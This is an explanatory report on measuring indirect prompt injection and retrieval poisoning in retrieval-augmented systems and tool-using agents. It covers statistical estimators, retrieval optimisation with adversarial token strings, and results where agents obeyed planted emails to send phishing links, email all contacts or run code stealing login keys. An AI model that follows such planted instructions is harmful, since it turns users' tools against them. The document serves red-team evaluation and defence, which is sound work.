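Not all zeros in the data are of this kind. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the planted instruction at five different points in an agent's work. In five scenarios, the attack never succeeded. That might mean it can't work in those scenarios, but an attack with a true success rate of 20% would also fail five times in a row about a third of the time. In the helpdesk example, the team can tell the two kinds of zero apart for the 28 questions by checking the search results, but not for the eight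 questions where the ticket reached the model but the attack failed all 10 times.

### Estimating success within k from repeated runs

A red team can better estimate the chance of success within five attempts by running each scenario more than five times and calculating what fraction of the possible groups of five attempts contain a success. Making only five attempts would give just a yes or no for each scenario.

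Suppose a scenario has $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the runs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 25 runs, 3 successes and $k=5$, this comes to

$$1-\frac{\binom{22}{5}}{\binom{25}{5}}=1-\frac{26{,}334}{53{,}130}\approx 50\%$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimator for programming problems. Kulal and colleagues had earlier defined the measure it estimates, pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ generated programs passes its tests. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@$k$ for $k$ up to 100. The same mathematics applies when a success is a helpdesk answer that names the attacker's form rather than a correct program.

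They also warn against the shortcut of inserting the observed success rate into the independence formula. For 3 successes in 25 runs, this gives $1-0.88^5\approx 47\%$, a little below the estimator's 50%. The shortcut is biased downwards because the observed rate varies by chance around the true one and $(1-p)^k$ curves upwards, so the errors don't cancel. The helpdesk calculation had a separate error, which came from combining unequal questions and made the result too high. More runs per question reduce the shortcut's bias but do not correct the error from combining questions.

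*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator assumes the $n$ samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt and that $n$ is reasonably large relative to $k$. It mainly criticizes evaluators who use $n$ for the number of test cases that a single program has to pass. Red teams can make a similar mistake by treating all 400 helpdesk runs as attempts at one scenario. With $n=400$, $c=24$ and $k=10$, the estimator then gives about 47%, almost the same wrong answer as the independence formula. Applying the estimator to each question separately and averaging the 40 results gives the correct figure of 10%.

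The team has to fix $n$ in advance, because stopping at the first success always makes $c$ equal to 1, and the estimate loses its guarantee. The runs also have to be able to vary. If the temperature is 0 and nothing else in the system changes, all 25 runs will give the same result.

### The beta-binomial model

The estimator can't be used for more runs than the team made of each question, and making 100 runs of every question may cost too much. To predict the result of 100 runs from ten, the team needs to assume how success rates vary from one question to another.

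The beta-binomial model assumes that each scenario has its own success rate $\theta_i$, which stays fixed over repeated attempts, and that these rates follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and when $\alpha$ is well below 1, many scenarios have rates close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the model to jailbreaking. For a scenario picked at random,

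$$P(\text{success within }k)=1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each fraction in the product is the probability that the next attempt fails after $j$ failures, and it rises with $j$. The independence formula leaves out this increase. If nine attempts on the same question have failed, the question is probably a hard one, so the tenth attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

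To find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Feng and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the success counts. They prefer this to the simpler method of fitting a curve to the observed percentages, which treats each percentage as exact even though one based on a few runs is noisy. In simulations with 159 requests, 10 runs per request gave considerably better estimates than 5, and 50 runs did almost as well as 1,000. On real jailbreaking data, their method used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

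A quicker method, good enough for the helpdesk example, is to choose the beta distribution that matches the mean and variance of the observed counts, which gives $\alpha\approx 0.054$ and $\beta\approx 0.84$. Under this model, the chance of success is 6% on the first attempt at a random question, 2.8% on the second if the first failed, and about 0.5% on the tenth if the first nine failed. The table compares the model's predictions with those of the independence formula and with the estimates from the counts.

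| Attempts per question | Independence formula, p = 6% | Beta-binomial | Beta-binomial with 28 questions fixed at zero | Estimate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 27% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 25% | 21% | not measured |

At 10 attempts the beta-binomial model predicts 16%, much closer to the observed 10% than the independence formula's 46%. The prediction is still too high because a beta distribution can give many questions a success probability near zero, but none a probability of exactly zero. With enough attempts the prediction therefore approaches 100%, even though the search never returns the ticket for 28 of the questions. The fourth column shows the prediction when those 28 are counted as certain failures and the beta distribution is fitted to the other 12. That prediction stays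 below 30% for any number of attempts.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) made a similar change to the model of Feng and colleagues, because many of the requests in its jailbreaking experiments never succeeded in 100 attempts. The model still fitted poorly, because a single beta curve couldn't represent both the group of requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the long tail that succeeded only rarely. The helpdesk data have the same problem on a small scale, since four questions succeed 60% of the time and no question has a success rate between zero and 60%. A red team should look at the success counts for each scenario before trusting a fitted curve, and if the counts form two clusters, it should report the clusters.

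Feng and colleagues also stress that the fitted values describe one set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge. In a retrieval-augmented system, the values depend on the document collection too. If the company deletes half its genuine tickets about expenses, the search may start to return the planted ticket for questions whose probability the team had fixed at zero.

### An attacker's attempts and the users' questions

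An attacker can make repeated attempts on a retrieval-augmented system by planting many documents in the hope that one works, or by planting a single document that may be retrieved for many users' questions. These two cases call for different calculations.

With many planted documents, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one success. The independence formula, with $k$ as the number of documents, is unsuitable here because documents planted in one collection mostly fail for the same reasons. If a question isn't about expenses, the search will probably return none of ten planted tickets about expenses. A filter that detects one of them is likely to detect the others. If the search does return several, they have to fit within the same $d$ places and the model processes them together in one run, so they make up a single trial with more planted text.

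*Prevented is Not Protected* reports smaller gains from extra planted passages than independent attempts would produce. The experiments planted false answers to 100 questions from each of two public datasets. With no defence, going from one planted passage per question to five raised the number of successes on HotpotQA from 35 to 77, where five independent attempts at 35% would have given 88. On Natural Questions the number rose from 42 to 59, where independence would have given 93. The judge was uncertain about some answers, including 25 for Natural Questions with five passages, but counting all 25 as successes would give only 84. Under one of the defences, the extra passages didn't help the attack: successes fell from 11 to 9 on HotpotQA and from 7 to 2 on Natural Questions. The researchers also found that a single planted passage was enough to reproduce most successes, which fits the view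 of Chang and colleagues that one well-made document can be enough once the search returns it.

A success rate can also cover a whole family of attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues report rates for one fixed attack and rates that count a case as successful if any of several attack templates got the false note saved. They describe the second kind as a best-of-family estimate that shouldn't be read as the success rate of any individual attack. It is useful for assessing an attacker who can try every template, but comparing it with another system's rate for a single template would be unfair. Neither formula fits an adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt in response to earlier failures, because the success rate changes from one attempt to the next.

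When one document meets many questions, the attacker does nothing after planting it. Pulipaka and colleagues call this a "one-to-many effect" in the case of saved notes, since one poisoned note can influence many later conversations. What matters here is usually how many users the attack reaches. If employees ask the helpdesk 500 questions about expenses a day, and each has on average a 6% chance of producing the attacker's form, the expected number of successes is

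$$500\times 0.06=30\text{ per day}$$

This calculation assumes that 6% is the right average for the questions employees ask. The questions don't have to be independent or equally vulnerable, because expected values add either way. If the 500 questions are spread evenly over the red team's 40, 50 of them will be among the four vulnerable ones, and the expected number of successes is 60% of 50, or 30. If the company reminds everyone to claim for home equipment and the share of those four questions doubles, the expected number doubles to 60, even with the same ticket and model.

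The expected number also doesn't show how much the total can vary when all 500 questions go to the same index. Suppose a filter has an even chance of removing the ticket before indexing. The expected number falls to 15 successes a day, but the actual number on any day is unlikely to be 15, because either the filter catches the ticket and no employees get the wrong form, or it misses the ticket and about 30 get the wrong form every day until someone notices.

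## Experiments on retrieval and ranking

The helpdesk calculations used an assumed retrieval rate of 30%. Many researchers never measure this rate because their set-ups, like those described earlier, make retrieval certain. Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) criticise the assumption that the injected text is "already in context". They measured how often a search returned the text for an ordinary question, and then what the model did with it.

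### One planted document in each of eleven collections

Chang and colleagues used 11 document collections from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search systems. The collections include web passages, medical papers, financial questions and fact-checking, and the largest, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages. The researchers drew 100 questions from each collection. To measure the retrieval rate at a depth of $d=5$, they added one planted document for each question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

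The planted text told the model to give the same fixed answer to any question. When the text contained only this instruction, which has no subject in common with the user's question, the search never returned it in any of the 11 collections. A helpdesk ticket about home equipment expenses is closer to a question on that subject and could be retrieved more often. A general introduction isn't enough, though. Chang and colleagues tested an earlier method that puts harmless company information before the instructions, and found a retrieval rate of effectively zero.

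They then added a short string of tokens, ten by default, optimised to make the planted document's embedding as similar as possible to that of one chosen question. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but the retrieval rate typically passed 80%, and sometimes 90%, with about 15 tokens. A simpler method, which copies the user's question into the planted text, reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

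The optimisation makes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. This costs $0.21 per question at OpenAI's or Voyage AI's prices and $0.76 for the most expensive model Chang and colleagues tried. The attacker has to know the question and be able to query the embedding model, but doesn't need to see the collection. Covering all 40 helpdesk questions would cost less than $10 at OpenAI's price. It might also take 40 planted tickets, since each document was built for one question.

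They claim in their abstract near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models". They tested one embedding model on all 11 collections and all eight models on one collection, FiQA, a set of finance questions, which covers 18 of the 88 possible combinations. On FiQA, every model returned the optimised text at least 90% of the time, so larger and newer models gave no visible protection.

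### Corpus competition

The size of a collection doesn't explain why some were harder to attack. Retrieval was near-perfect on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and also on NFCorpus, one of the smallest. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to "corpus competition", meaning how closely the best genuine documents match the question. If $b_d(q)$ is the similarity between question $q$ and the $d$-th best clean document, a planted document $x$ gets into the results when

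$$s(q,x)>b_d(q)$$

A million irrelevant documents leave $b_d(q)$ where it was, while five very relevant ones can raise it a good deal.

On NFCorpus, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity of about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 for those where it succeeded. These numbers don't give a threshold that developers could apply elsewhere, because different embedding models spread their scores differently. They also come from comparing successes with failures after the attacks were run. A more direct test would add relevant documents to a collection and check whether the attack becomes less effective. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 13 attacks on standard question-answering collections and expanded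 versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard collections and significantly worse on the expanded ones, as corpus competition would predict if the expansions added relevant material.

With $d=5$, a planted helpdesk ticket with a similarity of 0.76 is retrieved for a question whose fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.70, but not for one whose fifth-best scores 0.80. A red team can calculate $b_d(q)$ for every question from the clean collection to find which questions are easiest to attack. Repeating the calculation a month later shows whether changes to the collection have made them easier or harder to attack.

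### When the attacker guesses wrong

The near-perfect rates come from attacks optimised against the same embedding model the system uses. Chang and colleagues also built text for each of the eight models and searched for it with each of the others. Text built for one of the Qwen models usually worked on the other Qwen models. Text built for OpenAI's model reached the top five 74% of the time, averaged across the eight models, but only 20% of the time on Contriever, an older open model. Text built for any of the other seven models reached the top five on OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time.

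Every rate in this comparison is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as ten questions, so small differences between pairs of models mean little. The large gaps still matter to a red team, because if it builds its documents with one embedding model and the product uses another, a low retrieval rate may reflect the team's wrong guess about the model more than the product's resistance.

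The attacker also has to guess the question. When Chang and colleagues had the questions paraphrased, the retrieval rate dropped by less than 10% on most collections, and optimising for several paraphrases at once restored it. However, the paraphrases were mild. In their example, a question about opening a US bank account from home keeps most of its important words. The difference is much larger if the attacker expects a question about claiming for a monitor and an employee asks where to send a receipt.

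In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the question an attacker needs to know. They took 162 long questions from SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, and planted five documents for each, containing only some of the question's words. When the documents contained two random words, about a fifth of the question's useful ones, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. A partial guess can be enough, but this test gave the attacker five documents and counted the top ten results, while Chang and colleagues allowed one document and counted the top five.

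Agents, which are models that can call tools and take several steps, add another difficulty because they often rewrite the user's request before searching. Chang and colleagues found that the rewritten query sometimes differed substantially from the original. In one task, planted emails that copied the user's question reached the top five only 56% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the search queries, and 63% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Emails with the optimised string reached the top five every time. Both models used the same emails and search system, so the gap must come from their different queries or from chance. A team that swaps the language model in an agent therefore needs to measure retrieval again, even if the search system stays the same.

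### From retrieval to action

Prompt injection can fail often even when retrieval is nearly perfect. Chang and colleagues tested the fixed-answer instruction on all 11 collections with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families. They counted a success only if the model didn't already give that answer with the clean collection. Retrieval was near-perfect on both DBpedia and HotpotQA, but the average success rate across the models in their chart was about 93% on DBpedia and about 53% on HotpotQA. They describe success as "often close to 1", but fewer than a fifth of the model-collection pairs reached 90%.

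They then tested agents that could search a mailbox, send email, list contacts and run Python code. The mailbox came from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt company's email. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, and the researchers planted one email for each. They ran each test five times, so each figure below summarises 50 runs. The researchers used the planted emails to pursue five goals: making the agent give a fixed answer, send out a phishing link, copy the malicious instructions into an outgoing email, write to every contact, or run code that steals the user's login keys. They tried the last goal on both a single agent and a team of agents that divide up the work.

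The first column gives the rates under the assumption that the instructions were already in context. In the other three, the agent had to find the email, which contained the instructions along with a copy of the question, the optimised string, or both.

| Model and attacker's goal | Already in context | Copied question | Optimised string | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed answer | 4% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
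| GPT-4o, phishing link | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, copied instructions | 1% | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, email to all contacts | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, code, single agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, code, several agents | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fixed answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, phishing link | 87% | 51% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini, copied instructions | 83% | 46% | 46% | 64% |
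| GPT-4o-mini, email to all contacts | 47% | 64% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code, single agent | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code, several agents | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |

The agents retrieved the email in at least 98% of runs, except when it relied on a copied question to spread a phishing link and its own instructions. In those cases, they retrieved it in 56% and 63% of runs.

For the phishing link with a copied question, multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate at which the model obeys predicts the measured success rate fairly well. GPT-4o obeyed 77% of the time when the text was already in context, so the predicted rate is $0.56\times 0.77$, or 43%, and the measured rate was 38%. For GPT-4o-mini, the predicted rate is 55% and the measured rate was 51%. These two results alone might suggest that the "already in context" assumption is harmless if retrieval is measured separately.

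The single-agent code attack on GPT-4o-mini shows that this conclusion would be wrong. The agent retrieved the email every time, so multiplying the 4% by the retrieval rate still gives 4%, but the measured rates were 18%, 26% and 22%. In the phishing test with the optimised string, retrieval again succeeded every time, but GPT-4o-mini sent the link in only 64% of runs, below the 87% that the assumption would have predicted. The model also reads the text that gets a document retrieved, and that text can change what the model does next. Compliance therefore has to be measured on the same document that went through the search.

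It is unclear why the added text helps the attacker in some cases but not in others. Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to act on an email that more closely resembles the user's request. This fits the result for GPT-4o in the team of agents, where adding the optimised string to the copied question raised the success rate from 56% to 80%. But for GPT-4o-mini in the same setting, the success rate fell from 56% to 36% even though the similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

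GPT-4o alone ran the planted code in 2–4% of runs, but in a team of agents it did so in up to 80%. Chang and colleagues think the agent that runs code treats a request from another agent as harmless because it never receives the malicious email or the user's question. They may be right, but they also adapted the planted instructions for the team, so the two tests differ in wording as well as design. Measuring the effect of the team structure would require running the same instructions in both setups.

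Fifty runs on ten questions are also a small sample. The 26% for GPT-4o-mini is 13 successful runs and the 4% is two, a sizeable difference, but 18%, 22% and 26% are too close to rank. The table doesn't show whether the successes came from only a few questions, and the standard deviations that Chang and colleagues report describe only the variation between the five repeats.

### Planted false answers

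PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou, Geng and colleagues, is an earlier benchmark for planted facts, also published at USENIX Security. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants passages written to be retrieved for that question and to make the model give that answer. Later researchers often use PoisonedRAG as a baseline, so its success rate has been reported under many conditions.

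*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares PoisonedRAG with other attacks on four GPT models. On two question-answering collections, the search returned PoisonedRAG's text at least 99% of the time, but the models gave the wrong answer in only 52–83% of cases. Another attack, CPA, was retrieved every time but succeeded only 1–6% of the time. On the Natural Questions collection, a third attack, PIA, was retrieved less often than PoisonedRAG (90% against at least 99%) but succeeded more often with all four models. Ranking these attacks by retrieval rate alone would therefore put CPA near the top, even though it rarely succeeded.

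In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report retrieval and success separately. They planted five passages per target and gave the model five passages to read, using three collections and eight language models. Their retrieval measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's passages that are planted with the share of planted passages that reach the model. Because both numbers are five, the score equals the average share of the model's passages that are planted. It doesn't show how often at least one planted passage is retrieved, since a score of 0.8 could mean four planted passages on every question or five on 80% of questions and none on the rest.

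The separate figures still help show whether the search or the language model causes differences in success rates, which can't be determined from the final rates alone. On Natural Questions, passages from a comparison attack that plants disinformation took 96% of the places in the search results. The search doesn't depend on which language model reads the results, so all eight models received the same planted passages, but the attack's success rate ranged from 54% for gpt-oss-20b to 93% for an IBM Granite model.

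Wang and colleagues' own attack also succeeds more often than PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO (89–99% against 77–94%), though its passages take fewer of the places (84% against 88%). But it assumes a more capable attacker, who plants passages and also adds text to the user's question before it reaches the system, for example through a compromised browser plug-in. The added text steers the search and instructs the model directly, so the results are little evidence of how often an outsider who can only open a support ticket or send an email would succeed.

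### Keyword search and re-ranking

Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, and acknowledge that re-ranking and hybrid search, which combines embedding scores with keyword scores, could weaken their attack. Their agent tests used two OpenAI models from 2024, which are now several generations old. Work published in 2026 has examined both embedding and hybrid search, but with other attacks.

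*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 posts from a security forum and counted a pair as retrieved if both documents reached the top five. This happened in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with embedding search alone and in none with hybrid search, at any of three weightings of keywords against embeddings. Zero out of 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 7%. When Thornton optimised the documents for both keyword and embedding scores, 20–44% of the attacks succeeded. That test used 25 trials and a sample of only 2,000 posts, where there is presumably less competition, so the 44% can't be compared directly with the 38% for embedding search.

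Hybrid search gave no protection in Thornton's test on a sample of Wikipedia articles, where both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials. Thornton nevertheless reports 0% attack success there, because the documents also had to stay out of the results for ordinary questions, so that nobody would notice them, and they appeared for nearly all of those questions. For an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, the same result could count as 100% retrieval. The study's exact figures need confirmation, because it is the work of one independent researcher and two of its tables give different shares (62% and 48%) of the same 50 attacks on the forum that stayed hidden.

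Sung and colleagues found hybrid search much easier to get past. A single planted document containing the whole question reached the top ten for every SciFact question and 89% of NFCorpus questions. Keyword search ranks documents higher when they repeat words from the query, so it does little to keep out text that copies the question. Their collections were small, and their test was easier for the attacker than Thornton's because one planted document in the top ten counted as a success. Re-ranking the results for diversity, which is meant to remove near-duplicates, didn't change how often planted documents got through.

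Re-ranking for relevance is a harder test for attacks. In the shopping-assistant experiments described earlier, the re-ranker often removed descriptions that the search had found. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG and two other attacks on three collections and six language models. With embedding search alone, the three attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time. After the researchers split the documents into passages and added a re-ranker, the rates were 12–37%, with PoisonedRAG lowest or close to lowest at 12–17%. Since they introduced splitting and re-ranking together, this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop each caused.

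Nie and colleagues then built an attack designed to get past both the first search and the re-ranking, and it succeeded 89–96% of the time against the full system. In their main tests, the attacker could practise on open models of the same type as the system's re-ranker. A version that targeted only the first search succeeded about 15% of the time, much like the older attacks.

None of these experiments put Chang and colleagues' optimised text through a hybrid search or a relevance re-ranker. The text only has to score well with an embedding model and needn't share words with the question or read naturally, so either step might remove it. The version that also contains the user's question would probably do better in a keyword search. A red team whose product uses a re-ranker could test one document written without regard to it, to measure the retrieval rate for careless attackers, and another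 built to get past it, to measure the rate for attackers who have studied the system.

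## Experiments on how the context is filled

After the search selects passages, the system assembles them into the text that the model reads. The developer sets how long each passage is, how many to include, their order, and whether the model reads them together or one at a time. If there is too much text, the system has to cut or summarise it. Each step can change how much genuine material accompanies the planted text, and so how likely the model is to follow the planted instructions.

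De Stefano and colleagues carried out an early systematic test of these settings in 2024. They took 119 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages. Their collection held the pages that answered the questions, 3,000 unrelated pages, and one planted document with a false answer to the question under test. Most models did better on the original questions than on reworded ones, probably because they had seen the originals in training, so the researchers used the reworded versions. A program compared each answer with lists of accepted wordings and put it in one of four classes:

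- benign, if it contained the right answer only
- malicious, if it contained the attacker's answer only
- ambiguous, if it contained both
- inconclusive, if it contained neither

With no document planted, 74.8% of the answers were benign and the rest were inconclusive. Planting a document not optimised for retrieval reduced the benign share to 42.9%, with 19.3% of all answers malicious, 18.5% ambiguous and 19.3% inconclusive.

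### Counting ambiguous answers

The attack's success rate is therefore 19.3% or 37.8%, depending on whether ambiguous answers count as successes. Neither choice is right for every attack. An employee whose helpdesk answer names two claims forms may well use the attacker's. But a program that matches wordings also labels an answer ambiguous when it mentions the false version only to reject it, which doesn't help the attacker.

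The choice also affects whether a defence appears to work. De Stefano and colleagues combined the settings that had seemed safest individually: longer passages with more overlap, a different embedding model, twice the retrieval depth, and GPT-4 in place of Llama 3 8B. The table compares this hardened configuration with the default for two kinds of planted document.

| Planted document and configuration | Malicious | Ambiguous | Both together |
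|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised, default | 19.3% | 18.5% | 37.8% |
| Not optimised, hardened | 21.0% | 4.2% | 25.2% |
| With a copy of the question, default | 38.7% | 19.3% | 58.0% |
| With a copy of the question, hardened | 31.9% | 4.2% | 36.1% |

If only malicious answers count as successful attacks, the hardened configuration did slightly worse against the plain document and somewhat better against the other document. If ambiguous answers count too, it cut the success rate by a third or more against both documents. De Stefano and colleagues concluded that the settings were largely ineffective as a defence, which fits the first count much better than the second. Since they changed the model along with everything else, the comparison doesn't show which change made ambiguous answers rarer.

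Their main figures differ for the same reason. For most of the attacks, the share of malicious answers levelled off at around 40% at best, and the total came close to 60% when ambiguous answers were included.

### Why better ranking brought limited gains

Most of the attacks in the experiment add text to a planted document to move it up the search results. In this collection, that text was hardly needed, because the planted documents already discussed the subject of the question, unlike the bare instructions that Chang and colleagues' searches never returned, and competed with only one genuine page. Without optimisation, an average of 1.9 of the model's six passages came from the planted document. Two versions of one ranking method raised this to just under 2.0, and 18.5% of the answers were malicious, slightly fewer than with the unoptimised document.

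Copying the question into the document worked better, with 2.6 planted passages on average and twice as many malicious answers (46 of 119, up from 23). But benign answers fell only from 51 to 46, while inconclusive ones fell from 23 to 4. The totals suggest that the better-ranked document mostly produced malicious answers where the system had previously had no usable answer, and seldom replaced a correct one. A higher rank doesn't remove the genuine page from the context, so the model can still base its answer on that page.

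Splitting a document also makes the added text less effective when it puts that text and the false answer in different passages. On average, 18.3% of answers were malicious when the added text was at the start, compared with 27.4% when it was next to the false answer. This is an increase of about half, although De Stefano and colleagues write that placing the text next to the false answer typically doubles the malicious share.

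### Passage size and overlap

A longer passage is more likely to keep a planted claim together with the text that makes it convincing. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that short passages can separate the claim from that text, but give it more chances of being retrieved if they overlap. Long passages also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because the embedding of a passage that covers several subjects matches none of them closely. Mu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in ordinary use, where overlong passages scatter the model's attention and very short ones break up the meaning.

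The effect of overlap is easy to calculate. If passages are $\ell$ characters long and neighbours share $o$ characters, a new passage starts every $\ell-o$ characters, so a given sentence appears in about

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell-o}$$

passages. That is 1.25 for the default configuration (1,000 characters with 200 shared) and 2 for the hardened one (1,200 with 600 shared). Overlap duplicates genuine sentences at the same rate, so it doesn't favour the attacker by itself. De Stefano and colleagues tried passages of 400 to 1,800 characters and overlaps of up to 800, and the share of benign answers rose only slightly at the higher values.

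### Retrieval depth

Increasing the retrieval depth $d$ gives a low-ranked planted passage a better chance of reaching the context, but it also surrounds a high-ranked one with more genuine text. The end-to-end rate is the product of the retrieval rate, $R(d)$, and the compliance rate, $C(d)$. As $d$ grows, $C(d)$ can fall, but $R(d)$ can't unless the system later cuts some of the retrieved text. The table extends the helpdesk example with invented figures, and its row for a depth of 6 has the rates used earlier.

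| Depth | Questions that retrieve the ticket | Compliance rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 40 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 9 of 40 | 30% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 12 of 40 | 20% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 16 of 40 | 12% | 4.8% |

A team that compared depths of 1 and 3 would conclude that greater depth helps the attacker, but a team that compared 3 and 12 would conclude the opposite.

De Stefano and colleagues tested retrieval depths of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and found that smaller depths helped the attacker, especially with optimised documents. This makes sense for documents that already rank near the top, because a shallow search may return only those documents.

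Later experiments gave different results. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested a single planted passage, framed as a correction, alongside varying numbers of genuine passages, and found that the number of genuine passages hardly affected the attack's success. The researchers always put the planted passage in the context, so they measured only $C(d)$, which was nearly flat. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that most attacks on the standard Natural Questions collection stayed highly effective at every depth. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that the effect of greater depth varied by attack, but each of its results comes from a single run of 100 questions, without intervals.

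The results disagree partly because newer attacks plant more persuasive passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests CorruptRAG-AS, an attack whose retrieval scores imply one planted passage among five. It produced the attacker's answer for 84–98% of questions, depending on the collection and the GPT model. De Stefano and colleagues' best attacks in the default configuration succeeded about 39% of the time, with two or three planted passages among six. The two studies also used different models and judges, so the gap isn't due to the passages alone, but 40% is clearly not a ceiling for retrieval-augmented systems. De Stefano and colleagues expected this, and described the attacks of 2024 as being in their infancy.

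### Competing documents and several planted ones

Genuine documents on the same question can protect a system in two ways. They can take places in the context that planted passages would have filled, which is the corpus competition described earlier, and they can give the model more evidence against any planted passages that are still retrieved.

De Stefano and colleagues added up to six planted documents and up to six genuine ones to the context for 20 of their questions. With six planted documents, the success rate was about 60% when there was one genuine document, 55% with two and 45% with four. (This 60% is separate from the nearly 60% that comes from counting ambiguous answers.) Two plain planted documents did about as well as one optimised document. Each of the 20 questions accounts for five percentage points, and the 95% intervals are 36–81% for 12 successes and 23–68% for 9, so the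 decline from 60% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They expanded Natural Questions with more texts that contain the right answers, and the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11%. The attack's retrieval score only halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, so displacement probably explains only part of the fall. Many of the planted passages that still reached the model probably failed to change its answer. On the expanded collections, retrieving more passages brought in more planted text but did not raise the success rate.

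Some attacks' success rates fell less in the harder setting. The second version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50%. The first version, CorruptRAG-AS, fell from 89% to 14%, although Zhang and colleagues name it as an example of an attack that keeps a high success rate in that setting.

How much an attacker gains from planting several documents depends on how well each works alone. *Prevented is Not Protected* reports that, in one set of experiments with five planted passages per question, at least one passage was enough by itself in 91 of 92 successes. Extra documents can still raise the success rate, as De Stefano and colleagues found, even though the model doesn't need to see them together. If only one passage in five is convincing, an attacker who plants all five is much more likely to include it than one who plants a single passage at random.

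### Reading passages one at a time

Genuine passages help less if the model doesn't read them together with the planted one. When the model revises a draft passage by passage, a planted passage at the start shapes the draft, while one at the end can replace a correct draft. When the model answers from each passage separately and scores the answers, the system returns a false answer if it scores highest.

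De Stefano and colleagues tested these patterns alongside the usual single prompt. When the model answered from each passage separately and another call merged the answers, only about 20% of answers were right even without an attack. One re-ranking model also lowered the attacks' success rate, but it halved performance on the clean collection. A red team has to report accuracy without an attack alongside the attack's success rate, because a low success rate means little if the system no longer answers its users' questions.

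Changing the temperature had no marked effect on the success rate, and neither did changing top-p, a setting that limits the model's choice to the most probable tokens. Results for individual questions may still have varied. As in the claims-form example, a temperature of 0 can rule out the attacker's answer to one question and make it certain for another. Across many questions, such changes can cancel out in the average.

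### Position in a long context

Developers can now give a model whole reports or mailboxes, so the planted text may be a few sentences among tens of thousands of words. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models overlook such text in academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads, using 100 synthetic documents of each kind. They placed the same type of instruction near the front, in the middle or near the end.

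| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The difference in code review is large, even after accounting for the 13% of code changes that the model approved in the attacker's favour without an attack. The email differences are within the margin of error for 100 documents. CV screening can't show an effect, because the attack succeeded every time.

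Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, also found the end of a document most effective, in their case for agents. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted text, so their figures are compliance rates. With GPT-4o calling tools, the rate was 39.5% at the start of a document, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding rates were 2.3%, 3.3% and 5.7% in office tasks, and 12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0% in coding. The 0.4-point gap between start and end in coding is too small to support their description of the end as consistently more effective. They suggest a recency effect, in which text has more influence the closer it is to the point where the model starts to act.

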